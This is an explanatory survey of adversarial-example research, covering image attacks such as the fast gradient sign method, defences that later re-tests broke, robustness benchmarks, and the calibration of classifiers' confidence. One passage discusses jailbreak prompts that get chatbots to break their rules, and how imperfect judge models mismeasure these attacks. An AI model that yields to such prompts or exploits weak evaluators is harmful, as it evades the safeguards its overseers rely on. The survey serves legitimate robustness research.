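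Shalizi had a similar thought and wrote, "Someone should try this for a support vector machine". Biggio and colleagues had done so the year before. In one example, they altered a handwritten 3 so that a linear support vector machine classified it as a 7. A longer account of such attacks, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), had been on arXiv since January. Shalizi, a well-read statistician with a direct interest in the question, evidently didn't know of either paper, and it seems nobody else in the room did. The Cagliari group did not put the 2013 paper on arXiv until August 2017, which probably made it harder to find.

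### How tiny changes add up

A month after the reading group met, Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation close to Choi's suggestion. They began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε can raise the score most by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight. Each change increases the score, so with *n* inputs and an average absolute weight of *m*, the score rises by ε*mn*.

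Consider a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks. It has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Digital images usually record brightness in 256 levels, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the full range. If the average absolute weight is 0.01, changing every number by one level moves the score by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

In a two-class classifier whose score is the logarithm of the odds, a shift of that size can raise the confidence in the wrong class from 5% to 95%. Nobody would see the difference in the image, because no pixel has changed by more than one level.

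Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and the sign of each change is chosen by coin toss, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.015, which is nearly 400 times less. The number of inputs matters too. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has only 784 inputs, and a change of one level in each would move the score by 0.03. (This comparison keeps the average weight the same. Trained models with more inputs may have smaller weights, and the gap would then be narrower.)

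The sum is much like the one in a spam filter. A spammer who wants to change few words picks the ones with the largest weights, whereas someone altering a photograph can change every pixel slightly, and the effects add up.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. Close to a given image, the gradient can therefore stand in for the weights. They called the resulting attack the fast gradient sign method:

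η = ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label and θ the network's internal numbers. *J* is the loss, which training tries to reduce, and it is high when the network gives the correct label little confidence. ∇ₓ is the gradient of that loss with respect to each pixel value. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, multiplies it by ε, and adds the result, η, to the image. Training calculates gradients by the same procedure, so the attack takes about as much computation as one training step on that image.

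In the paper's best-known picture, the network GoogLeNet identifies a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change too small to see, it classifies the image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the attack raised one network's error rate to 89.4%, and the network's confidence in its wrong answers averaged 97.6%. The changes to the digits were larger, up to a quarter of the brightness range, but people could still read them easily. A linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of the altered digits wrong.

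That last result is good evidence that depth isn't required, which is a problem for any theory that blames the complexity of deep networks. The success of the one-step attack on deep networks also supports the linear account, but less decisively. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the method produces a top-1 error of around 63–69% on ImageNet for ε from 2 to 32 brightness levels. If networks were linear over that whole range, a change 16 times as large should cause far more errors. The linear approximation seems to hold near the original image and break down further away.

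The ceiling also means the fast method understates how vulnerable a network is. It left about a third of those ImageNet answers correct, whereas the slow search by Szegedy and colleagues had succeeded on every image they tried.

### Why this version caught on

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered images as well as ordinary ones, but generating enough altered images with L-BFGS took too much computation for extensive experiments. The fast attack let Goodfellow and colleagues produce new ones throughout training. Adversarial training cut a network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network remained overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the altered digits it still misclassified.

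Adversarial training also improved ordinary accuracy. In one comparison, the error on unaltered digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, trained five times from different random starts, averaged 0.782%. Goodfellow and colleagues reported this as the best result yet on a version of MNIST that gives the network no information about which pixels are neighbours, where the previous best was 0.79%. They acknowledged that the difference, less than one image in a test set of 10,000, was statistically meaningless, but a reviewer who cared only about accuracy could still count it as a record.

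Other researchers could start work with existing image datasets such as MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet, so nobody had to collect data or persuade colleagues to trust a new dataset. They reported an error rate at a stated ε, which fitted into the same kind of table as any other error rate. Software also made the work easier. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a package that includes the fast gradient sign method as a ready-made function.

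This warning about deep learning was also hard to ignore because it came from people who had helped advance the field, so it did not look like an attack by a rival camp. Ilya Sutskever, who worked on the 2013 paper, had helped build AlexNet. Christian Szegedy was the lead author of the GoogLeNet paper, and Ian Goodfellow had introduced generative adversarial networks earlier in 2014.

It is hard to say which of these advantages mattered most, but the Cagliari group's experience narrows the possibilities. Their attack also used gradients and took little computation. They had tested it on MNIST, reported error rates, and released their own software, *AdversariaLib* (2016), with the 3-to-7 attack as a worked example. This did not bring deep learning researchers to the subject. The group lacked a demonstration on the networks that everyone was then excited about, pictures in which the change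 was invisible, and authors whom the deep learning community already followed. The work of Szegedy and colleagues had all three, so their effects can't be separated.

Biggio and Roli complain that researchers came to think of an adversarial example as the smallest change that produces an error. That is a sensible way to study how sensitive a network is, but a real attacker has no reason to stop at the first error and will usually make whatever changes the situation allows. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, because a classifier that does better against weak attacks may do worse against strong ones, and an error rate measured at a single ε doesn't show this.

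### From a contest to 16,000 papers

Researchers at Google, including Goodfellow, organised a competition on adversarial attacks and defences at NIPS in 2017. It had three contests, one for programs that altered images to cause any error, one for programs that aimed for a particular wrong class, and one for classifiers meant to withstand both. The organisers limited how much each pixel could change and ran the attacks against the defences. A team from Tsinghua University won all three contests. Robustness now had a public ranking at the field's largest conference, four years after the first preprint, much as speech recognition had gained one in the 1980s.

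By then the number of papers was rising quickly. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 on arXiv in the two years before they wrote, or at least six a month. Carlini kept an unfiltered list of papers on adversarial examples, and by November 2019 he said it had more than 1,000 entries. It had 13,697 when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced a continuation. By 1 September 2026, Waseda University had added 2,806 papers, bringing the total to 16,503. The additions average about 240 a month, roughly forty times the rate Biggio and Roli reported.

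ArXiv as a whole only about tripled over those years, so papers on adversarial attacks came to make up a much larger share of it. Their share of machine learning papers must have risen less, because machine learning grew faster than the rest of arXiv.

The definition has also loosened. A program trained on Carlini's entries now adds any new paper it rates at least 40% likely to belong. The list for August 2026 includes many papers on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get chatbots to break their own rules, and on attackers who tamper with training data. It also includes one on detecting machine-written Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, rated 71% likely to belong. The total of 2,806 papers is therefore better understood as covering attacks on machine learning in general, including altered images.

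Most entries on these lists are preprints, and many never reached a leading conference. Awards are a more selective sign of acceptance. In 2022 ICML gave its Test of Time award to a 2012 paper by Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Laskov on corrupting the training data of support vector machines, so the older security research eventually won recognition from the wider field. ICLR (2024) created a similar prize and considered papers from its first two conferences, in 2013 and 2014. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, on a method for learning to generate data, won, and the paper by Szegedy and colleagues was runner-up (AIhub, *Congratulations to the ICLR2024 test of time and outstanding paper award winners*, 2024). Goodfellow and colleagues' paper was eligible the following year, when ICLR (2025) gave the award to Adam, an algorithm most deep learning researchers have used to train networks.

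## How broken defences led to shared rules for testing robustness

Many papers on adversarial examples propose a defence, meaning a way to build or train a classifier so that altered images no longer fool it. By 2018 such papers were appearing regularly at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and the subject had gained the legitimacy it had lacked five years earlier. But acceptance by a conference was poor evidence that a defence worked. In 2018 and 2020, two teams with some members in common re-tested 22 of the accepted defences and defeated 20 of them at least in part.

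### Why weak tests give high scores

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every change an adversary is allowed to make. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually let the adversary change each colour value, which ranges from 0 to 255, by up to 8. Each image contains 3,072 colour values, and each value can take up to 17 settings, so the number of permitted versions of one image can have 3,780 digits.

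Nobody can try every allowed perturbation of an input, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is generally intractable. Random sampling doesn't help much. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

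Researchers therefore use an attack, a program that searches for a harmful change, and count the images the classifier still gets right. Suppose a classifier gets 9,000 of 10,000 unaltered images right, and an attack finds harmful changes for 3,000 of those. Its score of 60% under attack is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on some of the other 6,000 images. A second attack might also fail on 6,000 of the correctly classified images, but not the same 6,000. If both attacks fail on only 4,000 images, the bound falls to 40%. For some networks, a mathematical proof can give a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues left such proofs out of their comparison because they often greatly underestimate robustness.

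Because the test images are fixed, even a careless test of ordinary accuracy is usually about right, but a careless test of robustness gives a score that is too high. Reviewers who favour high scores will therefore tend to favour badly tested defences, even if every author is honest.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Goodfellow and colleagues had trained networks on images altered by their fast, one-step attack, which did not guarantee protection against stronger ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began with the guarantee they wanted and wrote it as a min-max problem:

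min_θ 𝔼 [ max_{δ ∈ S} *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *L* the loss, δ a change from the permitted set *S*, and 𝔼 the average over all images. In the inner part, an attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most. In the outer part, an engineer chooses the network's internal numbers, θ, so that even this change does little harm.

Training alternates between attacking the network and adjusting it. The attack alters each image in small steps that raise the network's loss, keeping the changes within the permitted range. The software then adjusts the network to classify the altered images correctly, and the next round of attacks targets the adjusted network.

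The method works only if the attack finds something close to the worst change. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the loss was nearly the same for all of them. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated worse changes might exist.

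In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017), Aleksander Madry and his colleagues reported that their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. They wrote that secure neural networks were "within reach", released their code and challenged other researchers to attack the networks. Researchers soon reported much higher scores for other defences.

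### Nine methods from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested the methods accepted at ICLR that year that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, except for two that offered mathematical proofs. This left nine, one of which detected adversarial examples and was not strictly a defence. Because they did not choose papers that looked weak, their results fairly represent what the conference had accepted.

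Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. An attack uses the gradient to find which way to change each pixel. If a defence first rounds the pixel values into coarse steps, a tiny change usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the search stalls. The harmful changes still exist, and an attacker can find them by working around the rounding. Biggio and colleagues had encountered a version of this problem in 2013, when neural networks for detecting malicious PDFs seemed robust until they improved the attack.

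The re-tests defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly, always within the limits set in the original papers.

| Method | Dataset | Accuracy under attack, original paper | Accuracy under attack, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding pixel values, plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the image before classifying it | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
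| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

Adding the rounding defence to adversarial training made the network less robust than adversarial training alone. The claims held up for only two methods, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and another form of adversarial training for which much less had been claimed.

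The testing errors varied. One paper used a single-step attack, based on one random draw, to test a network that makes random choices. The paper on random resizing dismissed a more thorough attack as "computationally impossible", but that attack turned out to work. The rounding paper's own results included a sign that its testing was flawed. Images made to fool a different network cut the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the defended network left it at 80%. An attacker with full access could have used the first set of images, so the second figure should have been no higher than 67%.

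A reviewer who knew this rule could have caught that mistake by reading the paper. Most of the other mistakes were harder to find. Only four of the nine papers had complete source code available, and the team later reported spending five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them. No conference could expect that much work from volunteer reviewers with several papers each.

### A checklist and thirteen more failures

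A year later Athalye and Carlini wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* with seven other researchers, including Goodfellow and Mądry. They published its source files online so that others could revise it. They tell authors to state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, assume the attacker knows how the defence works, and then try as hard as possible to break the defence. An attack designed for a particular defence is called an adaptive attack, and they call an evaluation without a serious attempt at one "fundamentally flawed".

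The guide's checklist also includes tests whose results can be interpreted without special expertise. Attacks with many steps should do better than attacks with one. Accuracy should fall as the permitted change to the input grows, and reach the level of random guessing when the change is large enough. Carlini and colleagues asked authors not to rely on the fast gradient sign method alone, since its inventors had never meant it as a strong test. They warned that a useless defence could satisfy every item, and began the checklist by telling readers not to follow it mindlessly.

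Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, looked at whether testing had improved. They chose thirteen defences accepted at recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, taking one example of each idea to cover a wide range. They fixed the list before attacking anything and reported every result. They defeated all thirteen, and reduced most of them to the accuracy of an undefended network. Twelve of the teams behind the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. The results show that the problem wasn't confined to one idea or one conference, although thirteen papers chosen for variety can't establish a failure rate for the whole literature.

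Testing had improved in some ways. The share of defence papers that tried an adaptive attack had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, and code was available for all thirteen defences, either publicly or on request. But many papers had reused an attack designed for somebody else's defence. Others had the attack maximise a quantity that could be high even when the classifier was still correct, so even a perfect search could fail to fool the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues called the problem "methodological rather than technical". They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

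In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) was most troubled that defences were failing for the same reason as before. Several papers argued at length that their defences did more than obstruct the attacker's search, and all of them were wrong. Carlini blamed a shortage of qualified reviewers as well as the difficulty of the tests. Each recent conference had received between 50 and 100 defence papers, so a few were likely to reach reviewers who didn't know how to check them. Authors also had little reason to be thorough, because someone who breaks their own defence after six months' work has nothing to publish. Reviewers tended to reject papers that claimed protection only under restricted conditions, which pushed authors towards claims that were almost certainly false.

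These are one expert's impressions, but they fit the evidence from the re-tests. They also suggest that a field can accept a problem before enough of its members can judge the solutions. Judging calibration takes less of this expertise, because anyone with a model's answers and confidences can calculate the score without having to imagine an opponent.

### RobustBench and its scores

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Croce and colleagues still wanted a common score, and in 2020 they launched RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness. It uses AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that needs no tuning by hand. Three use gradients in different ways and the fourth uses none. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. When Croce and colleagues applied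 the suite to published defences, almost all of them scored lower than their original papers had reported.

RobustBench's organisers made automated testing workable by limiting which defences could enter. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices or run their own search for each image, because these features often defeat standard attacks without adding real robustness. The organisers admit that these exclusions may bias the ranking. They run AutoAttack themselves, flag results that look unreliable, and invite outsiders to design tougher tests. The leaderboard also shows any lower scores that outsiders find.

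The standard suite has also spread beyond papers about defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which is mainly about privacy, uses AutoAttack to measure robustness. The paper says the suite is popular because its fixed settings, automatic checks and varied attacks fit the 2019 advice well.

On CIFAR-10, with the limit of 8 steps per colour value, the best model dated October 2020, the month RobustBench launched, has a robust accuracy of 65.87%. The current leader, presented at ICML in 2024, has 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, so AutoAttack can change its answer from right to wrong on about one image in five. Robust accuracy is now far higher than the 46% of 2017, but progress has been slow for such a heavily studied problem, and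 the leading model's training used 300 million extra synthetic images.

The second entry shows why the ranking still needs human testers. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but a test tailored to its design lowered the score to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses only the AutoAttack figures, so it names this entry the most robust model.

Bunzel mainly examines how much accuracy models lose on unaltered images when they are made robust. The 98 models on this leaderboard average 53.44% accuracy under attack and 87.49% on unaltered images. Ordinary networks of the same or similar design do about 7.6 percentage points better on unaltered images. In 2014 adversarial training had slightly improved accuracy on handwritten digits, but by the time of RobustBench, researchers working on robustness usually had to accept a worse score on the older benchmark. A separate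 leaderboard gave their work its own state of the art.

The attacks need checking as well. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that many tests still use unverified code, mismatched models or unequal amounts of computation. Their group, which includes Biggio and Roli, built a benchmark that ranks attacks.

### Toy games and real attackers

A reliable robustness score is useful only if the test measures something that matters. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that most defence papers claiming to improve security were studying toy games. In the usual game, the attacker receives an image chosen at random and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues ask which real attacker would face those rules. Goodfellow, who had done much to popularise the subject, was a co-author.

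Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The streamer can crop the picture or film a television screen. Viewers will notice but won't mind, because they want to see the fight. Attackers may also be able to choose the starting image, or submit anything that doesn't look suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues therefore want every security paper to name at least one plausible situation that fits the rules it sets for attackers. They exempt earlier research on spam and malware, which often did this, and accept that people may study small changes for reasons other than security.

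Carlini and colleagues agree that the small-change rules are "highly limited", but defend them as a clear problem on which researchers can measure progress. They argue that a classifier that fails under these rules will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. This is true for the boxing stream, because someone who may make large changes to the video may also make small ones, so the extra freedom cannot raise the classifier's robust accuracy. The argument is weaker for someone who disguises their face in front of a security camera, because that person cannot set individual pixels and may be unable to produce a change that fools the classifier.

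Even where the argument holds, it shows only that failing the small-change test is a bad sign. A network that passed could still fail on a cropped or re-filmed video. The test is therefore a fair way to find out whether researchers can solve a simple case, but passing it is a poor reason to install a defence. Carlini and colleagues say that a company may be right to refuse any loss of ordinary accuracy if attacks are unlikely and errors under attack would do little harm.

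They also give a reason for the test that doesn't depend on criminals. An attack looks for the worst case, so it can reveal rare failures that random trials would miss. If a determined search finds no failure, an accident is unlikely to cause one.

### The same questions for language models

Researchers have since turned much of their attention to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to prompts that get them to produce harmful text. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue that this shift has made robustness harder to define, achieve and measure.

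An attack on an image classifier works if it changes the predicted label. Harmful text has no comparable definition, and even people can struggle to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would be useful. Attacks on language models also have no natural limit like the 8 steps per colour value used for images, since any prompt might count as an attack. Without a definition of success and a limit on the attacker, nobody can state a robust accuracy for a language model as they can for an image classifier.

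Researchers often ask a second language model to judge the answers. Rando and colleagues point out that these judges make mistakes, and that some count harmless answers as successful attacks because the model did not refuse. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers as the judge. A model that refuses every request would also look safe, so a test has to measure usefulness too. That is difficult because a chatbot has no single task on which to measure it. Companies may also change their models without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat. When Rando and colleagues wrote, people were still better than automated searches at finding the worst prompts, so there was no real equivalent of AutoAttack.

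They consider the objection that researchers are finally doing what critics like Gilmer and colleagues asked for, by studying real systems and attackers without artificial limits. They agree that exposing a real weakness is valuable even when nobody can measure it precisely. For scientific understanding, though, they recommend narrow, exactly defined problems, like small changes to images. They also accept that newer language models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement in the worst case, which robust accuracy was meant to measure.

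## Calibration from weather forecasting to neural networks

Meteorologists were arguing about how to score forecasts long before anyone built a neural network. By 2005 machine learning researchers had published methods at ICML for checking whether a model's probabilities were accurate and for correcting them. Deep learning researchers made little use of these methods until 2017, when a team at Cornell University reported that several leading networks were far too confident.

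### Scoring a chance of rain

A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain isn't necessarily wrong if the day stays dry. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) looked for a way to score such forecasts that would encourage honesty. At the US Weather Bureau, where Brier worked, forecasters could sometimes get a better score by "playing the system" than by reporting what they believed.

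The Brier score compares the probability of each outcome with what happened, squares the differences, adds them up and averages over all occasions:

*P* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ (*f*ᵢⱼ − *E*ᵢⱼ)²

Here *f*ᵢⱼ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome *j* on day *i*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 2. If the true chance of rain is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% scores 0.32 on average, while one who exaggerates to 100% scores 0.40.

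In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the real forecasts scored 0.19. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored a worse 0.42. Those forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated, because it rained 30% of the time, but they would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Brier therefore warned that forecasts can match observed frequencies without being useful. The most useful forecasts are close to 0% or 100%.

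### From scores to probabilities

A support vector machine gives each example a score that says which of two classes it belongs to, but the score isn't a probability. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, wanted probabilities that other programs could use, and obtained them by passing the score *s* through an S-shaped curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*As* + *B*))

The numbers *A* and *B* set the curve's steepness and position. Engineers choose the values that make the correct answers most probable on a set of labelled examples. They should keep these examples out of the model's original training, because if the model had learned to separate them perfectly, the fitted curve would give only 0 or 1. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (Lin and colleagues, 2007) called Platt scaling popular and gave a more reliable way to compute it.

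*Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems. Each model was trained on 4,000 examples, and another 1,000 were used to correct its probabilities. Support vector machines and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, gave too few probabilities near 0 or 1, while naive Bayes, the method behind many early spam filters, gave too many. Platt scaling worked well for the first two, but its curve was the wrong shape for naive Bayes. Neural networks were already well calibrated, and Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana concluded that these networks "do not need post-training calibration".

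In January 2005, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil presented an earlier version of the study, which covered seven methods, at the annual meeting of the American Meteorological Society.

### Why deep learning researchers stopped checking

Nobody seems to have recorded a decision to drop the subject, so the reasons are partly guesswork. The 2005 result probably reassured people, although it came from networks trained on 4,000 examples to tell two classes apart, a much smaller task than ImageNet.

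Researchers also took reassurance from the usual training loss, because a network that minimized it with unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated. Matthias Minderer and colleagues at Google point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this guarantee can fail in practice because networks overfit their limited training data.

The ImageNet race also gave researchers no reason to check calibration, since neither top-1 nor top-5 accuracy uses a model's confidence. But researchers had neglected calibration before the race too. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, a 2012 ICML paper, says that research on learning from labelled examples had traditionally focused on reducing the number of misclassified test examples. Some researchers still went on publishing calibration methods for other kinds of model.

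### How Guo and colleagues measured overconfidence

Guo and colleagues tested 19 combinations of network and dataset. Most of the networks were recent image classifiers with up to 161 layers, including several versions of ResNet, the design that won the ImageNet competition in 2015. The others included the older five-layer LeNet and some networks that classify news articles or film reviews.

Their main measure was expected calibration error, which Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht had introduced in 2015. It sorts a model's predictions into bins by confidence. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, so the first held confidences up to about 6.7%. In each bin one takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions:

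ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *n*) × |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|

Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of predictions in bin *m*, and *n* is the total. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 of them at 95% confidence and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It makes the other 40 at 65% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%. Its calibration error is

0.60 × |0.75 − 0.95| + 0.40 × |0.60 − 0.65| = 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14.

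The model got 69 answers right, so its accuracy is 69%. If an engineer changes the two confidences to 75% and 60%, the calibration error falls to zero. The accuracy stays at 69% because no answer has changed, so the two versions would tie on an accuracy leaderboard.

In most of the tests the calibration error was between 4% and 10%. The largest was 16.53%, for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The less accurate LeNet had a calibration error of 4.85% on the same images.

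To look for causes of poor calibration, Guo and colleagues changed one feature of a network at a time. Calibration got worse when they made networks deeper or wider, added batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network during training), or reduced weight decay (a penalty on large weights). All of these changes had become common because they made networks more accurate or easier to train.

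Guo and colleagues suggested an explanation but did not claim to have proved it. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. Late in one training run on CIFAR-100, the loss on test images got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, so anyone measuring only accuracy had good reason to keep training. Memorisation may not be the only cause of overconfidence, though. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that logistic regression, a much simpler method, can be overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters.

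### Temperature scaling

The remedy in the 2017 paper was a version of Platt scaling with a single adjustable number, the temperature *T*. It works as follows:

1. Train the network as usual, then leave its internal numbers alone.
2. Run it on labelled validation images that it did not train on, and keep its raw score for every class.
3. Divide all the scores by *T* and convert them into probabilities with the softmax. Try different values of *T*, and keep the one that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood.
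4. Divide the scores for every new image by that same *T*.

If the raw scores for three classes are 4, 2 and 0, the softmax gives the first class a probability of 87%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 changes them to 2, 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 67%. The first class still has the highest score, so the network gives the same answer. A temperature below 1 makes a network more confident.

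A single temperature usually can't correct every confidence exactly. If the 100 predictions in the earlier example came from a two-class problem, the best temperature would be about 2.6. It would change the confidences to 76% and 56% instead of the ideal 75% and 60%, and reduce the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.02.

| Dataset | Network | Test error, before and after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
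|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Reuters news articles | Three-layer text network | 2.97% | 0.85% | 0.91% |

Finding the temperature took a fraction of a second. More flexible methods often did worse. Matrix scaling has to fit about 10,000 parameters for a problem with 100 classes, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 validation images for CIFAR-100. The method overfitted those images and raised the ResNet's calibration error to 25.49%. Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin, calibrated the same ResNet fairly well, but it changed some of the predictions and raised the test error to 34.78%.

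### When the images change

Temperature scaling relies on the validation images being similar to those the network will later classify. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when the two differ. They trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, then tested them on copies with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. They ran similar tests on text and ad-click records.

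Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling did well on ordinary and mildly distorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply on strongly distorted ones. On the advertising data, it had a worse Brier score than an uncorrected network.

The best method overall was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from several networks trained separately from different random starts. The networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar images, and averaging then lowers the confidence. Doubling the width of a single network did not have the same benefit. Five networks gave most of the improvement but took about five times as much computation to train and run as one.

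### Newer networks

The 2017 results suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks improved. Minderer and colleagues tested this in 2021 on 180 image models from 16 families. Some of the most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, especially two new designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer. Unlike ResNets, these designs do not use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

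Within most model families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated on heavily distorted ones. The amount of training data made little difference. One ResNet had a calibration error of about 0.018 after temperature scaling, whether its initial training used 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues concluded that a network's design mattered more for calibration than its size or the amount of training data.

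They also questioned how much calibration matters in practice. They considered a hospital that lets a model decline to answer when its confidence is low, with a fixed penalty for declining and a larger one for each mistake. They compared a more accurate model with a better calibrated one from the same family, and the more accurate model had the lower total penalty unless the models declined more than 70% of cases. This is a reason to put accuracy first when choosing between similar models, though different penalties could change the result. Temperature scaling can also improve the more accurate model's calibration.

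The trend has since changed again. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer image models were underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, had 86.2% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an error of 0.038. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt was slightly better calibrated, with an error of 0.016 compared with 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

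The newer models' calibration improved on distorted images, even though their accuracy fell. Distortion tends to make a network too confident for its accuracy, which partly cancelled these models' underconfidence. For the same reason, temperature scaling could make calibration worse, and at the strongest distortion it raised the calibration error of EVA, another new model, by 0.034.

Hekler and colleagues then retrained four of the designs on medical images, including breast ultrasound scans and chest X-rays. The ImageNet results did not hold for these images. Designs built on convolution were more accurate and better calibrated on all four medical datasets, and temperature scaling and similar corrections helped less on three of them. The study covers only six designs and does not establish why the newer ones were underconfident. The results are still a good reason for a hospital to measure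 calibration on its own images.

### Problems with the measure

Expected calibration error depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model makes 50 predictions at 92% confidence and gets all of them right, then makes 50 at 98% and gets 45 right. With ten bins of equal width, all 100 predictions fall in the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%. The calibration error is zero, although the model is underconfident in the first 50 predictions and overconfident in the last 50. Separate bins for the two groups would give an error of 0.08.

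Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that grouping predictions in this way can make calibration error look smaller than it is but never larger, provided there is enough data to measure each bin exactly. In their test of an ImageNet network after Platt scaling, the error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

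Using many bins causes a different problem, because each one then contains few predictions. A perfectly calibrated model that makes ten predictions at 70% confidence will often get six or eight right by chance instead of seven, and its measured accuracy will be off by about 11 percentage points on average. This error is smaller for accurate models. When Minderer and colleagues compared a set of ResNets, the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones depending on the number of bins.

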